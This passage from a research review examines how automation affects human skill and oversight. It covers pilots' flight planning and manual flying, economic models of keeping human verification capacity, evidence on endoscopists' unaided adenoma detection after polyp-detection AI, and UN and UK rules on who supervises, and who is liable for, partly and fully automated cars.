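A pilot may keep enough hand-flying skill to land safely but lose some precision, and have much more trouble working out where the aircraft is. But neither team compared pilots who used automation with pilots who did not. The long-haul and short-haul crews in the 2014 experiment both flew highly automated Airbuses with similar cockpits, and their practice differed mainly in how often they landed. The evidence shows that practice matters, but not how much practice pilots lose when work is divided in a particular way between them and the automation.

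### Planning by hand, by tablet or by turns

Katherine Volz and Michael Dorneich of Iowa State University varied the division of work by having students plan flights by hand, with an automated aid, or by alternating between the two. They tested the students over nine weeks. Volz and Dorneich (2020) published the results in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, and Volz (2018) gives the details in her master's thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation*.

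Volz first interviewed pilots, who named calculation and estimation as the planning skills that are hardest for beginners and most likely to fade. The pilots preferred to let software do the exact calculations, but made rough estimates in their heads to check its figures. A pilot who can no longer estimate may not notice that someone has typed in the wrong distance and that the aircraft will carry too little fuel. Losing a skill can thus make an operator worse at checking a working aid, as well as at coping without it.

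For the experiment, 59 students with no experience of flight planning learned to use an E6-B, a hand-held circular slide rule for flight calculations. They had to complete a practice test without errors before starting five sessions, held two weeks apart. In each session they answered six questions and weren't told whether their answers were right. In one question, they had to work out how far a plane would travel in an hour and 40 minutes at a ground speed of 110 knots (about 183 nautical miles). In a harder one, the course was 300°, the airspeed was 165 knots and the wind was 38 knots from 240°. The students had to work out the heading that would keep the plane on course (about 288°) and its ground speed (about 143 knots).

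Volz randomly assigned the students to three groups. The manual group used the slide rule in every session. The automation group used the slide rule in the first and last sessions, and used a tablet version that did the calculations in the three sessions between. The alternating group switched between the two each time, starting and finishing with the slide rule. Forty-six students completed all five sessions, an average of about 15 per group. The table shows the percentage of answers they got right, with sessions on the tablet marked "T".

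| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | 90 (T) | 45 | 95 (T) | 47 |
| Automation | 78 | 95 (T) | 97 (T) | 97 (T) | 37 |

Between the first and last sessions, the manual group lost 23 percentage points, the alternating group 28 and the automation group 41. The automation group's loss was significantly larger than the manual group's, but the alternating group's did not differ significantly from either. (The thesis's text gives the automation group's first score as 95 per cent, but this seems to be the second session's figure, copied by mistake.)

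Volz concludes that using the aid did not give students the practice they needed to keep their skill. The evidence supports this, more clearly for speed and effort than for accuracy. The three groups' accuracy scores in the last session did not differ significantly, so the accuracy result depends partly on the automation group having started slightly ahead. In that session, the automation group took 10.1 minutes, compared with 8.9 for the alternating group and 6.8 for the manual group, and found the work significantly harder than both other groups did.

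Even the manual group forgot a lot, nearly all of it in the first two weeks, before the aid could have made any difference. Further practice stopped the decline but didn't reverse it. These students had only just learned the method and never found out which answers they had got wrong. An experienced pilot who stops using a familiar method might forget more slowly.

The alternating group's results are the most interesting for deciding how to divide the work. Between the first and last sessions, this group practised by hand only once and the manual group three times, yet it finished within three points of the manual group. Over the three middle sessions, the manual group answered an average of 53 per cent of questions correctly, the alternating group 77 per cent and the automation group 96 per cent. Compared with full automation, alternating therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points during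 those sessions but left students about 10 points better when they had to work by hand. The 10-point difference is uncertain because the groups were small.

The experiment does not show whether the tablet did any harm beyond replacing practice. A fourth group that did no planning between the first and last sessions would have shown this. If that group had also scored 37 per cent, using the aid would have been no worse for the students' skill than doing no planning. The task was also much narrower than the planning that Smith's airline pilots did. The students calculated headings and fuel but never had to choose a route around a storm, so the results provide little evidence about how an aid affects that kind of judgement over time.

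### Returning a task for ten minutes

Handing a task back to the operator now and then is an old proposal, but most tests of it concern attention. The best known is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three half-hour sessions, participants did other work while trying to catch the failures of a computer that monitored the gauges, much the same task as in Parasuraman's earlier experiments.

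Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been catching too few failures did so. A control group left the gauges to the computer throughout. All three groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the computer resumed the job, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before.

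This experiment measured how often people noticed that the computer had failed in the 40 minutes or so after they had done the job themselves, so it tested vigilance rather than lasting skill. The gauges were also simple to read, so participants had little skill to lose. The ten minutes of manual work may have reminded them what a fault looked like, or shown them that the gauges needed watching. Either effect would be useful to an airline, but the experiment doesn't show that ten minutes of manual work a day would keep a pilot able to navigate after five years.

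In a 1991 report, Parasuraman and colleagues expected loss of skill to be more likely when a task stays automated for long periods between short spells of manual work. However, they tested only ten-minute cycles, which did no measurable harm. Volz's alternating group is closer to a test of long cycles, since its students went four weeks between manual sessions.

### Pilots who stop flying

Pilots who take a long break get out of practice with the automation as well as with manual flying. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report by the aerospace company Honeywell for the FAA, compared 24 pilots of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded what they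 said and did. Eleven of the pilots who had been away flew again five months later.

Pilots' knowledge of the automation faded most, including what the flight management system and the autopilot do and how they affect each other. They better remembered the basics of the engines and flight controls, the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic at Los Angeles. Among mental skills, gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away longest used those first three skills slightly less often.

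The finding that estimation is vulnerable agrees with what Volz's pilots told her. But planning held up fairly well in Lubold's study, while Casner's pilots had trouble deciding what to do next. These two results are only loosely comparable because Lubold's pilots still had their automation and Casner's did not. The Honeywell study also had only four pilots per type of aircraft in each group, and the researchers relied mainly on classifying what pilots said.

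Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away from flying. Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while waiting to land, and current pilots were as likely to struggle as the others. Lubold and colleagues suggest that pilots who always do a job the same way may stop exercising the underlying skill. But these pilots may never have learned the procedure well, and without earlier scores for the same people, a researcher cannot tell whether they lost the skill.

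Like Mosier's pilots, these pilots did not always accurately describe what they had done. An airline therefore can't rely on pilots to report when they need more practice, at least until it has trained them to judge their own performance.

### How much practice to pay for

In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low. Three years later, US government auditors found that the agency had no good way to determine how often pilots did so. Haslbeck's results support the FAA's advice, but Casner's suggest that it is incomplete, because a pilot who flies by hand along a route the computer has worked out does not practise navigation.

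Two economic models from 2026 describe how much an organisation would choose to spend on practice as its automation improved. Both cover workplace AI in general, and both treat human skill as a stock that declines unless someone maintains it.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI does a job better than its workers but sometimes fails. The model has two periods and four main variables: the worker's skill, the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works), the probability that it fails, and *engagement*, the share of the work the firm routes through the worker. When the AI works, engagement lowers output because the worker is worse at the job. When it fails, output depends entirely on the worker's skill. Engagement in the first period builds the skill the firm may need in the second.

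The worker keeps the same level of skill only if engagement equals

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill erodes, and φ is how fast the worker learns. In one example, Singh's team sets γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. If the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, the worker then needs to take part in 57 per cent of the work to stay at the same level. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, she needs to take part in 92 per cent, because its failures no longer give her much practice. But a more reliable AI also gives the firm less reason to pay for her practice, so the firm cuts her engagement just as she needs more of it.

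A firm that keeps its workers for both periods gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they learn the most from each hour, and stops once they are good enough to serve as a fallback. If workers can change jobs and all firms pay the same wages, firms may instead compete for the better workers by offering them work that builds their skills. The most skilled can then get the most practice.

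These results depend on the model's assumption that people learn most from an AI that fails at a moderate rate, since they need both good examples and chances to work alone. Singh and colleagues test some of their results under other assumptions. The model also leaves out checking. In it, the worker can only make a working AI's output worse, which poorly describes a pilot who notices an impossible fuel figure.

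In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) imagine an organisation that looks for errors with both human reviewers and an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The total evidence is the sum of what an untrained person would notice, what the reviewers' expertise adds, and what the checker adds. This total determines how many errors the organisation catches for a given rate of false alarms. Expertise shrinks by a fixed proportion in each period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. The organisation knows all this and chooses the spending that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

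The table shows the result for three checkers of different quality after a long spell without interruption, with false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
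| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker leads the organisation to keep less expertise, because expertise adds little while the checker works. With the best checker, untrained people contribute 0.25 of the model's units of evidence, expertise contributes 0.48 and the checker contributes 16. One more unit of expertise would raise detection by about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by about 16 points when it fails. If failures are rare, the organisation does not find that unit worth its cost.

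The organisation with the best checker has not made a mistake by its own standard. Over a long history that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the organisation with the worst checker misses 15.0 per cent. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 per cent on average and the other misses 23.0 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error can do during an interruption, which for an airline can matter more than the average over many years.

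The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. Gan and Gan point out that if one event both disables the checker and causes errors, an organisation that ignores this will keep too little expertise. The Air France accident was such a case, because the sensor failure both disconnected the autopilot and left the pilots with a problem to diagnose.

A regulator could instead set a minimum, for example that reviewers must always be able to catch half of the errors unaided. In the model, this raises costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker and leaves them unchanged for the other two, which already meet the minimum. Promising to retrain people after a failure would not be enough. If skill shrinks by 10 per cent per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation must start with about 1.37 times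 the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). An organisation could also accept more false alarms during an interruption. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent would increase the weakest organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

Neither model has been tested against data. Singh's team offers proofs and numerical examples. Gan and Gan state that no existing evidence isolates the process they describe, although they cite the pilot studies and a fall in doctors' unaided detection rates in colonoscopy as consistent with it. The pilot studies also suggest that both models may be too simple, because each treats skill as a single quantity, whereas Casner's pilots had kept one skill and were weak in another. An airline that measured only hand-flying could conclude that its pilots were getting enough practice when they could no longer diagnose a failed instrument.

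Gan and Gan propose testing their model by having an organisation record how much unaided work each person does and test everyone repeatedly without the checker, on new cases with known answers. The tests would have to be large to detect the skill that reviewers lose in a single period. They calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would be too few for this, though enough to show whether reviewers were far below a demanding standard.

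## Polyp detection in colonoscopy and doctors' unaided skill

Colonoscopy clinics come close to running the kind of test that Gan and Gan propose, because they already record doctors' detection rates and some switch their aid off on certain days. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

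Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. The doctor decides whether it is one and what to do about it. In the four-stage framework, the software shares the work of acquiring and analysing information but doesn't choose the action. The doctor also still does part of the watching, because the software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor has to steer the tube, wash the lining and look behind the folds. The software should therefore be a mild form of automation, well short of action selection, the stage where some researchers expect the harm to begin.

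Polyp-detection software often helps doctors find adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with the software and 36.7 per cent without. Results in everyday practice are more mixed. A trial at Zhou's hospital, Stanford, found no significant difference, and her unit did not keep the software.

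### A fall at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors work without polyp-detection software once they are used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it came on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

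The 19 doctors were very experienced. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for an average of 27.6 years.

| | Before the software | After, on days without it | After, on days with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors with enough cases to compare improved. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

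Some critics, including Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doubt that the doctors lost skill, because other measures did not fall significantly. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant because counts vary so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but a fall of a fifth would have been only about 0.01, too small for the study to detect reliably.

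The cancer figures are similarly uninformative. Doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after, too few to show a change either way. In UCSF CODEX's commentary *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique reassures patients that cancer detection did not fall. She argues more persuasively that cancers and large polyps are easier to see, so a less attentive doctor would mostly miss small polyps.

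### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, and a lot changed between these two periods. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since these patients may have replaced screening patients, but people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find.

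The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were slightly younger, and younger people have them less often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. They could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the tube, so faster inspection may explain the drop.

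The results on days with the software add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had found before, without any help. Both later rates could be lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less careful with or without the software. If the software made no difference, the three-point gap between days with and without it would still arise by chance about one time in five, so the study does not clearly show that the software helped.

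Chance may also have exaggerated the fall at some centres. Detection rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres with the highest initial rates (39.7 and 29.4 per cent), and changed much less at the other two. Siddique concludes that the best performers are most at risk, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that this pattern could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three regardless of its equipment. Without the centre that started highest, the overall fall would be about 4.5 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

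Every centre in the study had introduced the software, so the study could not show how much detection would have changed over the same months without it. In a published reply to letters, the study's authors describe it as designed to generate hypotheses.

If the fall is real, the trials that favour the software may overstate its benefit, because in many of them the same doctors may have worked both with and without it. If the trial lowered their unaided rate by six points, six of the eight points in the pooled result would come from worse unaided work and only two from the software. Zhou replies that this argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using the software.

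### Lost skill or changed attention

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise polyps. They did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget this skill in three months while still practising so much. By contrast, pilots who have trouble navigating by radio beacon have usually not done it for years.

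A change in how the doctors looked at the screen is more plausible. In an eye-tracking experiment that Zhou describes, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If that habit carried over to days without the software, doctors would miss polyps because no marks would appear. However, the experiment shows only what people do while the software is on.

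Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish complacency from loss of skill by what happens when the aid is removed. Complacency should end at once, because nothing is left to rely on, whereas a lost skill stays lost. The Polish result does not clearly fit either description, because the software was off when the doctors missed the adenomas but they would be using it again within days. To tell which it was, researchers would have to remove the software permanently and measure how quickly detection recovered.

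Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the study's title, argue that doctors are reallocating their skill more than losing it. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining and judging what is there. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong, and they recommend regularly working with it switched off. But the Polish doctors already examined nearly half of their patients without it, so if the software did cause the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

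### Norway, Japan and the United States

The closest thing to a replication did take the software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is quicker to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory result. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

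| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The measure left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could also have missed a decline in spotting those.

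Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the software is gone, which would fit a change of attention better than a loss of skill. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since they gained nothing from it. The less experienced ones did gain, but they were still learning. By the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, and would probably have improved anyway. Without a similar group who never used the software, no one can tell whether it held them back.

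A Japanese hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results fall above or below a target. This method shows gradual change sooner than comparing yearly averages. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the software arrived kept up a higher rate in the rooms without it. The others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a steady decline under continuous exposure, the condition the Polish doctors were in. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and all of them had access to the software.

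In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) raised a separate worry based on the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each, and Henry and East suggested that the software's boxes draw attention to trivial polyps at the expense of dangerous ones. They also cited a difference in severely abnormal adenomas, but it was small in the counts, which were 79 and 72. The published percentages make it look larger, apparently because they are shares of all the adenomas found, and doctors found many more small ones with the software.

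In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers argue that doctors would hardly have overlooked the cancers because of a few boxes, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not capture. That is reasonable, but such differences may also have affected the result on skill.

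The largest and best-designed study measured the effect of making detection software available, not doctors' unaided skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Forty-two randomly selected facilities received the software, and 97 others served as controls. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others.

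The comparison is between facilities with and without the software, so it includes any effect the software had on the doctors' own vigilance. The net effect was a gain of nearly five points. At the Polish centres, by contrast, the rate for all patients together fell from 28.4 to about 24 per cent after the software was introduced. The American result makes it unlikely that such software generally reduces the number of adenomas a clinic finds. It does not show how those doctors would perform if the software broke down, and Dominitz and colleagues state that the software's effect on their unaided skill remains undetermined.

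### When finding the thing is the skill

In colonoscopy, seeing an adenoma is often harder than deciding what to do about it. Doctors usually remove the adenomas they see, and much of the difference between a good doctor and a poor one is in how many they see. For many other operators, noticing an event is the easier part. A pilot can see that a gauge is in the red, but needs skill to work out why and what to do. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) describes detection in colonoscopy as a refined skill built on visual strategies that doctors develop over years.

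An aid that only watches can therefore take away the practice doctors need most, even though it leaves them in full charge of the decision, which needs less practice. The degree-of-automation ranking doesn't reflect this, because it counts automating an earlier stage as less automation whatever the job. The 2000 framework is better because, under it, designers should consider skill decay before choosing a level of automation for each stage. But they would have to work out which stage requires the skill, and this differs between a cockpit and an endoscopy room.

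How much doctors hand over also depends on the doctor. Barkun's team interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used the software. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every box. Those in mid-career searched for polyps themselves and used the software as a safety net. Most of the oldest group found the false alarms so distracting that they switched the software off. The device's profile is the same in all three cases, although the first group delegated some of the detection and the last delegated none. The interviews also give some reason to doubt that the Polish doctors came to rely on the software, because they had nearly 28 years' experience and similar doctors in Canada trusted it least. But thirteen interviews can't settle the matter, and the Polish doctors could not choose when the software was on.

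In surgery, by contrast, an aid that automates later stages may still let doctors exercise their skills. A team in Berlin and Leipzig tested a navigation system for an operation in which the surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. The system tracks the drill and stops it at the edge of the safe area, so it automates both the decision and the action. In the first experiment, 14 medical students and new doctors operated on artificial skulls with and without the system. They damaged the vein in three of the 14 operations without it and caused no injuries with it. The operations took 100 minutes with the system, compared with 64 without it, mainly because the drill kept stopping for technical reasons.

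To test the system's effect on learning, the team had 21 students practise the operation five times, 11 with the system and ten without, and then operate unaided. The researchers expected those who had trained with the system to do worse. Both groups improved, and neither injured any of the protected structures in the final test. The system made no significant difference to how much the students improved in speed, workload or awareness of the anatomy. A group of 21 is too small to rule out a modest effect, and few students had injured anything even before the practice, so the study could hardly have shown a difference in safety.

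The researchers suggest that the system worked like training wheels. The students still had to find their way through the bone, which they could see directly. Apart from stops for technical reasons, the system stepped in only when the drill reached the edge of the safe area. It resembles a critiquing aid, which lets the operator act first. Polyp software, by contrast, often marks a polyp before the doctor can notice it. A designer could delay the box until the polyp was about to leave the picture, so that the doctor would search first and the software would catch what the doctor missed. That might preserve the doctor's practice in searching, but it would leave less time to react, and someone would have to test whether detection suffered.

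The type of help also seemed to matter in a small experiment with a simulated surgical camera. Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, had 24 novices learn to point the camera at targets over four weekly sessions. Eight had no help, eight had an extra view of the tool from outside, and eight had a guide that showed which movements to make. In a fifth session without help, those who had trained with the extra view moved the tool along paths 1.57 times the ideal length on average, compared with 2.75 times for those who had followed the guide. The unaided group did not differ significantly from either. Another measure of path length showed no significant differences, so the experiment only hints that showing learners where they are may do less harm than telling them where to go, probably because they still have to work out the movement.

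### Whether doctors would notice

Macnamara, Philip Smith and their colleagues argue that people may not notice when their skills decline. Someone who stops doing a task knows he is out of practice, but a surgeon or radiologist with a good AI assistant keeps doing the task and getting good results, so she has no reason to suspect that she could no longer do it as well alone. Learners may also mistake what they achieve with the assistant for what they have learned.

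*Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* reports a randomised trial in which six Japanese colonoscopy trainees missed 25.6 per cent of adenomas with the software and 38.6 per cent without it. The software improved their performance while they used it, but they may not have learned more. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined how six doctors performed on their own after training, and those who had trained with the software did better. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain this result, but it is at least a reason not to assume that early use of the software stunts a doctor's development.

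Macnamara and colleagues make their argument without data, and wrote that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills. But a decline in doctors' skill would be hard to notice in colonoscopy. A doctor who misses an adenoma gets no sign of it at the time, and the adenoma may take years to become a cancer, if it ever does. A clinic that looks only at its overall detection rate may see that rate rise because of the software while the doctors' own searching gets worse.

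Keeping separate figures for work without the software, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, would help to monitor unaided skill, but not in individual doctors. On average, each doctor in the Polish study found adenomas in about 12 of 42 patients before the software arrived and in about 8 of 34 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in one doctor, a clinic would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from each period. Testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts had already found the polyps could give an answer sooner. This would show whether doctors still notice a polyp on the screen, but not whether they still steer the camera well enough to bring it into view.

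## Rules on who watches and who is responsible

Polyp-detection software, like most of the aids described so far, watches or advises while the person acts. In many new cars the roles are reversed, and the driver watches for mistakes while the car steers and brakes. Someone has to be responsible for a crash, so lawmakers and regulators have had to state whether the driver or the car is supposed to be watching.

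### Level 2: the car acts and the driver watches

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully automated). These levels are separate from the ten levels of deciding. At level 2, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise the car. At level 3, the car also watches the road, and the driver must take over when requested.

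A level 2 car automates much of the implementation stage. It also senses the road and selects many of its own actions, but it may not recognise everything that matters, so the driver has to acquire and analyse the same information again. Drivers therefore have to keep watching the road, which people do badly for long periods, even though they no longer do the steering that gave them a reason to watch.

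The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, set requirements for level 2 cars in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Under these rules, the driver is always responsible, even when the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. UNECE accepts that the car might not follow every country's traffic rules during such manoeuvres, and considers that the driver's involvement compensates for this.

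UNECE also warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less. The car must therefore monitor the driver by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. It warns a driver who seems disengaged, and stops if the driver still does not respond. But UNECE acknowledges that these checks cannot directly detect a wandering mind. A camera might not have caught Casner's pilots when their thoughts drifted from the flight.

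### What drivers do at level 2

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared level 2 with manual driving. About half took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

| Outcome | Independent samples | Average difference at level 2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower (not significant) |
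| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 17 | 0.51 more |
| Doing other tasks, such as using a phone | 10 | 0.28 more |

These results give little support to UNECE's claim that level 2 systems lower drivers' workload. The true average reduction is unlikely to exceed about 0.15 standard deviations. Drivers reported a clearly lower workload at level 2 in the five studies that gave them a side task in both modes, but not in the studies without one. So level 2 may lower workload mainly when drivers are doing something else, although they are supposed to be supervising the car.

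The gaze finding is the most reliable of the three. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel and the surroundings, and less at the road ahead and the mirrors. This effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Vasta and Biondi found signs that the workload and side-task findings depended on small studies with striking results, but no such signs for gaze.

More time looking away from the road is not necessarily more dangerous. US guidelines treat a task as distracting if single glances away from the road last longer than two seconds and the total exceeds 12 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 72 metres in two seconds. The meta-analysis gives an average in standard deviations, which does not show how many glances lasted longer than two seconds, and it did not measure crashes.

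The evidence on side tasks is weaker. The increase in side tasks was large in the three simulator samples (0.76) but small and not significant in the seven samples from real roads (0.11). One research team recorded two groups of drivers for at least a year. The group of 30 did more visual and manual side tasks at level 2, but the group of 120 did not. Experience may matter, since in another study on real roads, only the drivers already used to level 2 did more side tasks with it switched on. Studies of new users could therefore underestimate the problem.

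None of these studies tested a car approved under Regulation 171, because Vasta and Biondi finished their search four months before the regulation entered into force. Stricter checks on drivers may keep their eyes on the road for longer.

The level 2 rule makes drivers responsible for watching the car, which they tend to do less once it is steering. Regulators have a good reason for the rule, since it would be reckless to excuse drivers from watching a car that cannot handle every situation. But the legal duty may not make drivers better at supervising. In Mosier's experiment, pilots who felt accountable checked more carefully, but being made accountable by the experimenters did not have that effect.

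### Level 3: the car watches and may ask for help

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car performs the whole driving task on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the car to 60 km/h, but the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

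If the car detects a problem that it cannot drive through, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The handover then works as follows:

1. The car keeps driving and turns off anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens.
2. If the driver has not taken over within four seconds, it strengthens the warning.
3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the car checks that the driver is attentive before it switches the system off.
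4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a safe stop, ten seconds after the demand at the earliest.

At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. For this stop, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and at that rate it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres. It may stop in its own lane if it cannot reach a safer place. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once.

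The driver does not have to watch the road before a transition demand but must be available to respond to one. The car checks for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be asleep for about 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) even if the car begins to stop as early as the rule allows, 10 seconds after the demand. This delay would be alarming at level 2, but a level 3 car is meant to keep driving safely during it.

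### Who is liable in Britain

Regulation 157 sets requirements for cars and leaves rules on drivers' behaviour to each country. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines self-driving partly by whether anyone is monitoring. A car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To be authorised, a car must be able to travel this way safely and legally. A level 2 car does not qualify because it needs a supervisor.

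The Act uses the term *user-in-charge* for a person who could take control of the car but is not controlling it while a self-driving feature is engaged. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. An *authorised self-driving entity*, which could be the manufacturer, has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the required standard.

| Moment | Who controls the car | Is the person liable for driving offences? |
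|---|---|---|
| Before a transition demand | The car | No |
| During the transition period | The car, until the person takes over | No, until the person takes over |
| After the person takes over | The person | Yes, but not for the results of something the car did earlier, unless the person's own driving has also fallen below a careful and competent standard |
| After the period ends without a response | The car, which must deal with the situation safely | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to do so |

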